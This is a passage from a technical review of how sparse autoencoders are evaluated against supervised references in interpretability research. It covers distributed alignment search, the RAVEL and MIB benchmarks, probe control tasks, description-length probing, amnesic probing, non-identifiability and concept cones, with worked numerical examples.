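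Much of the improvement did not come from choosing latents. At layer 31, three quarters of the rise from 0.140 to 0.470 was already present in the unfiltered repeat. Arad and colleagues suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge could be responsible. The order of averaging may matter too. Wu and colleagues describe a harmonic mean for each answer, while Arad and colleagues average each of the three scores over five answers and then take the harmonic mean. Suppose one answer scores 2, 0 and 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. The first method gives both answers zero, while the second takes the harmonic mean of the averages 1, 1 and 2, which is 1.2. Averaging first can never lower the result, so the repeated SAE scores are not strictly comparable with the original scores for other methods.

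The filter also seems to drop a concept entirely when its latent has a low output score. For example, if an SAE scores 0.6 on 40 concepts and 0.1 on 60, its average is 0.30, and dropping the 60 raises the average to 0.60 without improving any latent. The averages for ReFT-r1 and prompting still cover every concept. The output score appears to identify latents that steer well, which helps anyone who can choose among latents. Showing that SAEs can rival ReFT-r1 would require scoring both on the same concepts, or finding a better latent for each dropped concept.

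Later work supports the point about selection. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested several methods and tasks, and found that choosing the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour was never the best option. Latents whose directions resembled a probe's often steered about as well, so searching for a single best latent can miss parts of a concept that is split across several. The range of steering strengths tested also matters. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), 46% of the latents at layer 36 of a nine-billion-parameter model needed a strength above the maximum tested, compared with 2.7% at layer 20.

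### A supervised method trained on interventions

The steering test gives a high score to any fluent, relevant answer that contains the concept, so it can't show whether an edit changed one variable inside the model without changing others. Researchers test this with *interchange interventions*. They run the model on a source prompt, copy part of an activation, and insert it while the model processes a different base prompt. If each prompt mentions a city and the copied part represents the city's country, the model should answer as if the base city were in the source city's country.

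*Distributed alignment search* (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns which part to copy. Let the columns of $Q$ be $k$ directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. With $a_b$ for the base activation and $a_s$ for the source activation, the edited activation is

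$$a' = a_b + QQ^\top (a_s - a_b).$$

Multiplying by $QQ^\top$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions. The model finishes its computation from $a'$, and the loss is low if it gives the answer it should give when only the concept has changed. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to lower this loss while the model's weights stay fixed.

DAS therefore needs someone to specify the right answer after each edit, as well as concept labels. The original method also requires choosing $k$, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that choice with a learned mask.

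A set of $k$ individual neurons (entries of the activation) is a special case of $k$ directions, so the best possible DAS solution is at least as good as the best set of $k$ neurons. This guarantee doesn't extend to SAE latents because the encoder is not linear, so a change to a few latents may not have the form of the equation above.

### Changing a city's country but not its continent

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for such edits. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, each with several attributes. The attributes for cities are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

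Take Paris as the base and Tokyo as the source, and suppose that activations have two entries. The country is encoded along $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the continent along $v = (-0.8, 0.6)$. France has the value 5 and Japan 10 along $u$, while Europe has the value 5 and Asia −5 along $v$. The activations are then

$$a_{\text{Paris}} = 5u + 5v = (-1, 7), \qquad a_{\text{Tokyo}} = 10u - 5v = (10, 5).$$

To change only the country, DAS with $Q = u$ computes

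$$a' = (-1, 7) + \big[u \cdot (11, -2)\big]\,u = (-1, 7) + 5\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2, 11).$$

The new activation has the value 10 along $u$ and still has 5 along $v$, so it represents a city in Japan and in Europe. Copying single neurons doesn't achieve this. Copying Tokyo's first entry gives $(10, 7)$, which has values of 11.6 along $u$ and −3.8 along $v$, closest to Japan and Asia. Copying Tokyo's second entry gives $(-1, 5)$, which has values of 3.4 and 3.8, so both attributes are unchanged.

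Huang and colleagues score an edit by asking the model about each attribute. *Cause* is the share of cases in which the target attribute changes to the source's value, and *Iso* is the share in which the other attributes keep theirs. The overall score is

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso}).$$

Suppose that after the edit the model says Paris is in Japan and in Asia but still says its people speak French. Cause is then 1, Iso is 0.5 and the score is 0.75. With no edit, a model that answers every question correctly has a Cause of 0, an Iso of 1 and a score of 0.50. This makes 0.50 a more natural baseline than chance.

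The researchers tested several methods on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, using the activation at the last token of the entity's name. One test used entities absent from training, and the other used new prompts.

| Method | New entities (%) | New prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
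| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The adversarial probe finds directions whose removal makes an attribute hard to predict. Like the SAE, it scored at or below roughly the score of an unmodified model. If 50% is the floor and the strongest version of DAS is the ceiling, the SAE's recovery score on new entities is (48.6 − 50)/(60.1 − 50), or −14%.

The SAE's dictionary may not be the only cause of that failure. The researchers chose latents with a classifier that predicts the attribute, so they again selected for detection. They also replaced the activation with the SAE's output, which discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Adding only the *change* in the decoder's output to the original activation would avoid that loss.

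Even the best method scores far below 100%. No supervised method fully separated a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude. Huang and colleagues point out that some attributes may not be separable in the model at all. If so, the shortfall comes from the model and should not count against an SAE.

### The same test with better selection

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed one of these weaknesses by selecting latents with a mask trained on interventions. The mask gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of its value comes from the source prompt, and training gradually pushes the weights toward 0 or 1. Their baseline was neurons selected with the same method, and their "skyline" was DAS.

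They tested four public SAEs on 40 cities whose country and continent GPT-2 Small knew. The table gives the results for changing the country at layer 1, with the overall score at layer 5 for comparison.

| Features | Country changed (%) | Continent kept (%) | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 |
| Neurons | 96 | 46 | 71 | 73 |
| OpenAI SAE (TopK) | 95 | 51 | 73 | 70 |
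| Bloom SAE | 49 | 36 | 43 | 64 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 44 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 44 |

Much like the neurons, the OpenAI SAE changed the country almost every time but also changed the continent in about half of the cases. Using neurons as the floor tests whether the SAE improves on them, and gives a recovery score of 9% at layer 1 and −14% at layer 5. Using 50 as the floor tests whether the SAE can edit at all, and gives 52% and 45%.

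Some of the shortfall again comes from reconstruction. At layer 1, the model kept only 56% of its knowledge of the cities when its activation was replaced with the Bloom SAE's reconstruction, without any edit. With the last SAE in the table, it kept 1%, which is hard to reconcile with the 86% of edits that produced the right country.

The ceiling of 94 may be too high for other cities. The researchers split pairs of cities into training and test sets, so the same 40 cities appeared in both. GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 entries, and at layer 1 DAS copied about three quarters of its dimensions to change the country. With that many dimensions, it could have fitted these particular cities. The benchmark's test on unseen entities guards against this, and DAS scored much lower on it, although the model and the number of attributes also differed.

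### More variables and larger models

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to other tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. For each task, they wrote down a simple algorithm that the model might be using. For example, the algorithm for addition has a variable that records whether to carry a one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying the source's carry should change the answer from 42 to 32. The score is the percentage of edits for which the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

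The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. Masks trained on interventions select both the neurons and the SAE latents.

| Variable | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City's continent | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| City's country | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Position of the right option in a quiz | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
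| Letter of the right option | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Carrying a one | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |

DAS has the highest average for every variable except the carry, and SAE latents do no better than neurons. The masks were trained on the effects of edits, so it is harder to attribute the SAEs' low scores to choosing latents by how well they detect a concept.

Mueller and colleagues call DAS a skyline for unsupervised methods, but the figures in parentheses show that it is also a fitted ceiling. When the concept was the letter of the correct option, copying the whole activation at the best layer worked every time, while DAS reached 97%. DAS could have matched the whole activation by using every dimension, so the gap came from its training or from the number of dimensions it used.

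There is no usable ceiling for the carry. The researchers consider the Gemma results to be at chance, and suggest that the models may not represent a carry or may represent it nonlinearly. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team in a later competition on the same benchmark got significantly better results with nonlinear methods. The linear version of DAS therefore set the ceiling too low for some variables.

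### Can the search create the effect it finds?

A ceiling based on interventions can also be too high. DAS looks for any directions that produce the desired answers, and these may work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use.

Suppose the first entry of an activation records a city's country, but no later layer reads it. The second entry is zero for all ordinary inputs, but later layers would change the country in the answer if it moved. The base activation is $(1, 0)$ and the source activation is $(-1, 0)$. With the diagonal direction $u = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, DAS gives

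$$a' = (1, 0) + \big[u \cdot (-2, 0)\big]\,u = (1, 0) + (-1, -1) = (0, -1).$$

The second entry has moved, so the answer changes. DAS has used a record that the model does not use to activate a mechanism that is normally inactive. Training on ordinary activations would not push an SAE to learn a latent for the second entry, because that entry never varies in them. The SAE would therefore score worse in the comparison, even though it had described the activations correctly.

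In the example, the value along $u$ comes from a real input, but the combined activation $(0, -1)$ never occurs naturally. Interchange interventions can therefore produce unnatural activations even if they only insert values that occur naturally, which Mueller and colleagues give as a reason to prefer them to adding noise. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as assigning activity that has no effect on behaviour to a separate subspace. The unread entry belongs there, but a loss that depends only on getting the right answer doesn't ensure that DAS puts it there.

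Copying the whole activation is a more useful check. In the example, this gives $(-1, 0)$ and doesn't change the answer, so the concept cannot normally pass through this location. For the quiz letter, copying the whole activation at Gemma's best layer gives a perfect score, which shows that this information does pass through that layer. It doesn't show that DAS found the right directions within the activation, which could contain both directions that normally carry the information and directions that don't.

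Tests on new inputs catch solutions that fit only the training examples, but they would miss the diagonal direction, which works for every city. DAS failed to make Gemma carry a one, which suggests that optimisation cannot produce every desired effect. Training DAS on deliberately wrong answers would directly measure how far optimisation can produce arbitrary effects, and the resulting score could serve as a floor.

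An edit may have an unnatural goal, such as moving a city to Japan while keeping it in Europe. No real city is in both, so a model might store only the country and work out the continent from it. Correctly editing the country would then change the continent too, and the benchmark would count that as an error.

Even a perfect score on natural-looking edits may not show what a subspace represents. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score means interventions have the same effects in the network and in the proposed algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports such a match for a variable recording whether one word entails another. When the researchers examined the subspace, they found that it could be split into parts representing the identities of the words. Copying the subspace changed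 the model's output on entailment, but the subspace held the words' identities, from which the model could compute that output.

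## Can the supervised extractor itself mislead?

DAS can find directions that produce the right answers through a pathway the network does not normally use, and a probe can mislead in a similar way. A probe is trained to predict the labels, whether or not it does so by detecting the concept they describe. It may memorise which words go with which label, or detect another concept that occurs in the same texts. If the probe is well fitted, its score is still a true maximum for its class of readouts on that data. But a researcher who judges an SAE against that score usually wants to know how well the network represents the concept, and for that purpose the ceiling is too high.

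### Random labels as a test of memorisation

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can achieve by memorising. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the *control task*, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. For example, "cat" might always be tagged as a verb and "ran" as a number. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

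| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer adds 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Its slightly higher score on the real task may reflect greater capacity rather than extra information in the activations. Shrinking the layer to 10 units barely lowers the score on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the usual way to restrain probes, did not make this probe more selective.

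Memorisation helps on test sentences only because words recur. Hewitt and Liang point out that the best possible control score is the share of test words that also occurred in training, plus lucky guesses on the rest. It therefore matters that a word keeps the same random label each time it occurs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes a control task only as one that gives inputs random labels. If each occurrence of a word got its own random label, even a huge probe would score at chance on new data, and the control would make every probe look selective.

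Selectivity is also a poor figure to subtract from a ceiling. Pimentel and colleagues object that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, where the best strategy is pure memorisation. The two tasks therefore reward different abilities. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a related problem. Its method, which obtains tags by prompting the language model, reached 74% on random tags. That would make it the least selective of the methods compared, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come entirely from the probe.

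A control is more informative when it targets a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations, copied from a model's written reasoning, will lead to a correct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on them. The shuffle preserves each position's success rate, so a real probe can beat its control only by using something other than position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. In a benchmark of text concepts, one could shuffle labels among texts of the same length or topic.

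### Charging the probe for its capacity

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability $p$, sending that label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is close to zero when the probe is confident and right. Bob does not start with a trained probe, so the total must also include the information needed to produce one.

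In *online coding*, Alice sends a first block of labels without a probe, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels and use them to encode the next block, after which they retrain on everything sent so far. With $n_i$ labels in block $i$ and an average cost of $c_i$ bits per label, the total is

$$L = n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{i \ge 2} n_i c_i.$$

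In an invented example with 1,600 yes-or-no labels, one concept follows a simple rule in the activations, while the other requires the probe to memorise many separate cases.

| Block | Labels | Simple rule: bits per label | Total bits | Memorised: bits per label | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.30 | 30 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.20 | 40 | 0.80 | 160 |
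| 4 | 400 | 0.15 | 60 | 0.50 | 200 |
| 5 | 800 | 0.10 | 80 | 0.10 | 80 |
| All | 1,600 | | 310 | | 635 |

The two probes do equally well on the last block, so a test at the end of training would not distinguish them. But the memorised labels take twice as many bits, because their probe needed far more examples to learn them.

Voita and Titov measured description length on Hewitt and Liang's two tasks. At ELMo's first contextual layer, it was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 for the random ones. The layer below gives each word the same vector in every context, which is ideal for memorising. There, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3% to 93.7%), but their description length was still greater, at 302 kilobits compared with 173. Across ten probe designs at this layer, ranking the two tasks by accuracy gave the wrong order in eight cases, while ranking them by description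 length gave the right order in all ten.

A second version of the method sends the probe's weights explicitly and trains the probe to keep their encoded length short. Training pruned two hidden layers of 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, and to 272 and 260 for the random tags. Description length is thus one way to define the "ease" of extraction, which Pimentel and colleagues left undefined. *Pareto Probing* (2020) instead reports accuracy and complexity side by side, and argues that a method that ignores the trade-off between them is easy to game.

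The same accounting could compare a probe with a label-selected latent. Bob can have the SAE in advance, because training it requires no labels. Alice then needs 14 bits to identify one of 16,384 latents and perhaps 6 more for a threshold. Suppose each label then takes an average of 0.35 bits to encode with the latent and 0.20 with the probe, so the probe is the more accurate detector, but its weights take 300 bits. For 1,000 labels, the latent gives the shorter description, at 20 + 350 = 370 bits to the probe's 300 + 200 = 500. For 10,000 labels, the probe's description is shorter if its weights still take 300 bits, at 2,300 bits to 3,520.

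### Information that the network does not use

A probe can pass all these tests and still detect something the network doesn't use for its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one training set, every sentence had its main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They trained the same networks on an equally large sample of ordinary sentence pairs for comparison. They then probed both versions for tense, using different verbs to train and test the probe so that it could not succeed by memorising verbs.

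In a typical network, the probe reached 82.9% accuracy after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 63–64% but was still nearly the same after both kinds of training.

Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task in which the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. A probe detected the "c" well above chance, although it was noise for the task. The probe did worse on networks with smaller activations, which suggests that spare capacity lets networks keep information the task doesn't require.

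Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, test use directly by removing a concept and seeing whether the model gets worse. For a probe direction $w$, the basic step is

$$a' = a - \frac{w \cdot a}{\|w\|^2}\,w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$. Another probe may still find the concept in the remaining directions, so the researchers train a new one, remove what it finds, and continue until a linear probe does hardly better than always guessing the most common label. To check that the damage is specific to the concept, they also remove the same number of random directions.

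They applied this to BERT's final activations. The model predicts words from these activations with 94% accuracy when the input includes the word being predicted.

| Concept | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word prediction without the concept (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
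| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe finds phrase boundaries much better than guessing, yet removing that information doesn't hurt word prediction at all. Part of speech clearly matters, since removing it lowers accuracy by 28 points more than removing random directions. The drop to 7% after removing grammatical relations is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing almost any 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations would ruin them.

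"Unused" here means unused for one task at one place in the network. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase-boundary information lowered its accuracy by about 1 point, slightly more than removing random directions did. Removing it in the middle layers, where the model may still be computing the sentence's structure, also hurt performance somewhat.

An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, so it has reason to include a latent for a concept that the activations encode but the model doesn't use, such as phrase boundaries. If that latent is missing, it matters less to someone who wants to know which concepts drive the model's predictions. An ordinary probe can't distinguish concepts the model uses from those it only encodes, unlike DAS, which learns its directions from the effects of edits.

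### When two concepts occur together

A probe can also lower an SAE's relative score when the SAE has separated two concepts correctly. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 texts, half of them legal. Of the legal texts, 90% are formal, compared with 10% of the others. The activation has two entries. The first is 1 for 70% of the legal texts and 0 for all other texts, because the network fails to recognise some legal language. The second is 1 if the text is formal and 0 if it isn't. Within each group, the two entries are independent:

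| Activation | Legal texts | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 315 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 35 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 135 | 50 |
| (0, 0) | 15 | 450 |

An SAE learns one latent for each entry, which is the right decomposition. Its legal latent fires on 350 legal texts and no others, so its accuracy is (350 + 500)/1,000 = 0.85. The best linear probe fires whenever either entry is 1. It makes 50 + 15 = 65 mistakes, so its accuracy is 0.935. With chance as the floor, the legal latent's recovery score is 0.35/0.435, or about 80%. The missing 20% comes from the probe's use of formality as evidence of legal language, not from any legal information missing from the SAE.

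Choosing a latent by its accuracy on the labels makes the problem worse. The formality latent fires on 450 legal texts and 50 others, so its accuracy is 0.90. The search therefore picks it over the legal latent, which is the right one, and the SAE's recovery score is 92%, higher than it would be with the legal latent.

The researcher can expose the shortcut with a new test set in which half of the legal texts and half of the others are formal:

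| Detector | Original texts | Balanced texts |
|---|---|---|
| Legal latent | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Formality latent | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Probe trained on original texts | 0.935 | 0.675 |
| Probe trained on balanced texts | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If the old probe remains the ceiling, the legal latent's recovery on the balanced texts is 0.35/0.175, or 200%. If the ceiling is instead a probe retrained on balanced texts, which ignores formality, recovery is 100%. The same latent scores 80%, 200% and 100% in the three calculations.

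Balancing works only for correlated concepts the researcher has thought of. Removing the old probe's direction doesn't solve the problem, because that direction also contains formality. If the model then got worse at some task, either concept could be the cause. Elazar and colleagues warn that their method has the same problem, because its classifiers can use any feature that correlates with the label. As a partial check, they gave the correct labels back to the damaged model and retrained its output layer. This restored word prediction for most concepts but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so removing those relations had also destroyed other information.

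### Brittle probes in current language models

Shortcuts remain a problem in larger models. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes that detect malicious requests. Their accuracy was consistently above 98% on new examples from the training datasets, but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on other datasets. The paper concludes that the probes had learned superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. An SAE with a latent that actually tracks harmful intent could easily score below 98% on the original datasets and still beat the probe on the others.

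*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann showing that probes for truth failed on simple variations such as negated statements. Marks and Tegmark suggested that the probes might track features that merely accompany truth in the training data. The 2026 study therefore gives more weight to performance on unfamiliar datasets than on familiar ones.

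To look for a shortcut, researchers can run a probe on ordinary text and see where it responds most strongly. Kantamneni and colleagues did this with 2.8 million tokens of general text to trace their ChatGPT detector's reliance on punctuation. SAE latents can also help identify suspicious labels. In a dataset of headlines from Barack Obama's presidency, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.78, but its description was about strings of numbers.

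Restricting researchers to simple probes would reduce some of these risks, but it can also set the ceiling too low. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicts from a model's activations whether it will answer a question correctly. For the open model GPT-OSS-20B at its high reasoning setting, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.64 and a small neural network had 0.76. An unsupervised nonlinear readout with an AUROC of 0.60 would have a recovery score of 71% against the linear probe and 38% against the neural network. But the neural network was not always better. Its performance at predicting the *rate* of correct answers fell more sharply at high reasoning settings than the linear probe's did.

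### How each fault changes the recovery score

Suppose the floor is 0.50, the unsupervised score is 0.75 and an accurate ceiling would be 0.85. The recovery score should be 0.25/0.35, or 71%. If a shortcut raises the ceiling by 0.05, recovery falls to 63%. If poor fitting lowers the ceiling by 0.05, recovery rises to 83%. The second error is larger because it shrinks the denominator.

| Fault | Ceiling | Recovery score |
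|---|---|---|
| Probe memorises words that recur in the test | Too high | Too low |
| Probe reads a correlated concept | Too high | Too low for the right latent, but possibly high for the wrong one |
| Network contains the concept but does not use it | Too high for questions about use | Too low |
| Too few labels or poor regularisation | Too low | Too high |
| Linear probe misses nonlinear information | Too low for nonlinear readouts | Too high |
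| Probe's shortcut fails on the test data | Too low | Too high, possibly above 100% |

A probe can have several of these faults at once. A shortcut might raise its score by 0.05 while poor fitting lowers it by 0.05, and the ceiling would then be correct by accident. A plausible score is therefore no evidence that the probe is sound.

A badly chosen layer can also lower the ceiling. Henry compared directions taken from the layer where a concept's examples were furthest apart with directions from a later layer, where the concept's direction seemed to have settled. The later directions did better in 69% of 493 cases. But when he compared them with directions from other layers at a similar depth, they did better only 53% of the time, which is no better than chance. Their advantage came from being later in the network rather than from the specific point he had identified. An SAE at the badly chosen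 layer is limited in the same way as the probe, so its recovery score could still be fair, but both methods would understate how well the network represents the concept.

Random mistakes in the test labels affect a recovery score less than one might expect. If a fraction $e$ of the labels in a balanced test set is flipped at random, an accuracy of $s$ becomes

$$s' = s(1-e) + (1-s)e, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s' - 0.5 = (1-2e)(s - 0.5).$$

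Randomly flipping a fraction $e$ of the labels multiplies the margin above chance by $1-2e$ for both the unsupervised score and the ceiling, so the ratio of the two margins, the recovery, does not change. With 10% of labels flipped, the unsupervised score falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and the ceiling from 0.85 to 0.78, but recovery is still 71%. This holds only if the probe was trained on clean labels or had enough data to overcome the errors. Systematic mistakes do not cancel in this way. If annotators tend to mark formal texts as legal, a probe can learn to repeat their errors, which raises the ceiling, while a latent that detects legal language correctly gets a lower score.

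## Which concepts does a labelled reference leave out?

Labels can be accurate and still incomplete, because people annotate only the concepts they have thought of. An extra latent for an unlabelled concept, such as the one for names beginning with E in the indirect-object study, has little effect on a score, since a test that looks up the best latent for each label ignores the rest of the dictionary. An SAE that divides up the same information differently is harder to evaluate, because its latents match the labels poorly and the score alone doesn't show whether the dictionary is bad or just different.

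### Many dictionaries for the same activations

Suppose that a network's activations have two entries, $z_1$ and $z_2$, which are independent standard normal numbers. One SAE has four latents, for the positive and negative parts of each entry:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_1),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2),\quad \mathrm{ReLU}(-z_2).$$

Another SAE does the same with the diagonals $s = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $t = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Both SAEs reconstruct every activation perfectly, with two active latents at a time and coefficients that add up to 1.60 on average. Like $z_1$ and $z_2$, $s$ and $t$ are independent standard normal variables, so the activations give no reason to prefer either dictionary.

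Now an annotator labels each input by whether $z_1$ is positive. The first SAE has a latent that detects this with 100% accuracy. The best latent in the second SAE points 45° away and has 75% accuracy. Its recovery score is therefore 50%, on a scale where chance scores 0% and a perfect linear probe scores 100%. If the annotator had labelled the sign of $s$ instead, the two SAEs would have swapped scores.

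Statisticians call this *non-identifiability*, meaning that several explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves that any two or more independent factors can be transformed into new factors that mix all the old ones but have exactly the same distribution. An unsupervised method therefore cannot recover the factors without assumptions about them or about how they produce the data.

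Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, apply this reasoning to SAEs and similar methods. They treat a concept extractor as part of a model with two components: how often each concept occurs, and how concepts produce activations. In one of their examples, an activation has only two possible states, $u$ and $v$, each occurring half the time. One model explains this with two equally common concepts, $c$ and $d$, where $c$ always produces $u$ and $d$ always produces $v$. Another model has a concept $a$ that is present three quarters of the time and produces $u$ in two thirds of cases and $v$ in the rest, while a rarer concept $b$ always produces $v$. State $u$ then occurs with probability

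$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2},$$

exactly as in the first model. But given state $v$, the first model is certain that the concept was $d$, while the second considers $a$ and $b$ equally likely.

The second model gets its flexibility from randomness in how concepts produce activations. Squires and Ravikumar prove that restricting this randomness removes part of the ambiguity. Suppose every candidate model first applies a one-to-one function to the concepts and then adds the same known noise. Under mild further conditions, two models that fit the same data can then differ only in how they encode the concepts. The rotation from $z_1$ and $z_2$ to the diagonals is one such re-encoding.

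Further assumptions can rule out more re-encodings, because a re-encoding must fit what is assumed about both the concepts and how they combine. If the concepts are independent, normally distributed numbers that combine linearly, every rotation remains possible. If they are independent but not normally distributed, classical results leave only trivial changes, such as reordering or rescaling them. Sparse concepts are far from normally distributed, so SAEs may find the right ones, as a TopK SAE did in the synthetic experiment by Korznikov and colleagues when all features were equally common.

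Non-identifiability therefore doesn't explain every low score. But nobody knows whether real activations meet the conditions for a unique answer, and SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn different concepts.

### Concept bottleneck models as a partial reference

If the activations cannot settle which dictionary is right, human concepts might help to choose one. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, take these concepts from *concept bottleneck models*. A model of this kind for classifying birds might first estimate whether the bird has a hooked beak and red wings, and then use only these estimates to predict the species. From an activation $a$, the model computes concept scores $\hat{c}$ and class probabilities $\hat{y}$:

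$$\hat{c} = \sigma(W_c\,a + b_c), \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_y\,\hat{c} + b_y).$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each score into a number between 0 and 1. Each row of $W_c$ is a direction for one concept, so this part of the model is a set of linear probes.

In the original design, training minimises the class error plus a constant times the concept-label error. Training both parts together can shift a concept away from its human meaning if that helps to predict the class. A sequential version avoids this by training the concept scores first and then holding them fixed. Other versions need no concept labels. One uses GPT-3 to list useful concepts and converts them into directions with CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space. However, the network may not be able to detect the listed concepts.

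Rocchi and colleagues mainly use the original design. One of their datasets, CUB, is a collection of bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes. They keep the 168 that occur in enough species and assign them to species by majority vote, so every photograph of a species gets the same labels, even if the bird's beak is hidden. For ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images, they use 3,545 concepts annotated by a vision-language model, so the reference is itself another model's output.

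They ask whether a small subset of an SAE's latents can recover the labelled concepts, without treating those concepts as a complete ground truth. An SAE has to represent everything that helps to reconstruct an activation, so it should have many latents that match no label. If a small subset does recover the labelled concepts, the SAE is a more plausible choice among the many that fit the data. If none of its latents match anything recognisable, there is reason to doubt the whole dictionary. By this reasoning, a low score on a few labels is only weak evidence against an SAE, because the annotators may have divided the images differently from the network.

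### Does one cone contain the other?

To make the comparison, Rocchi and colleagues use the fact that SAE coefficients and concept scores are never negative. The vectors that one can build from a dictionary's directions $d_j$ with nonnegative weights form a *concept cone*:

$$C_D = \Big\{\sum_j \alpha_j d_j \;:\; \alpha_j \ge 0\Big\}.$$

In two dimensions, the cone of two directions is usually the wedge between them. For each concept direction $v_i$ from the bottleneck model, the researchers look for weights that rebuild it from the SAE's directions:

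$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \Big\|v_i - \sum_j \alpha_j d_j\Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j \alpha_j.$$

The second term favours solutions with few latents. If $\hat{v}_i$ is the rebuilt direction, the *coverage* of the SAE is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_i \|\hat{v}_i\|^2}{\sum_i \|v_i\|^2}.$$

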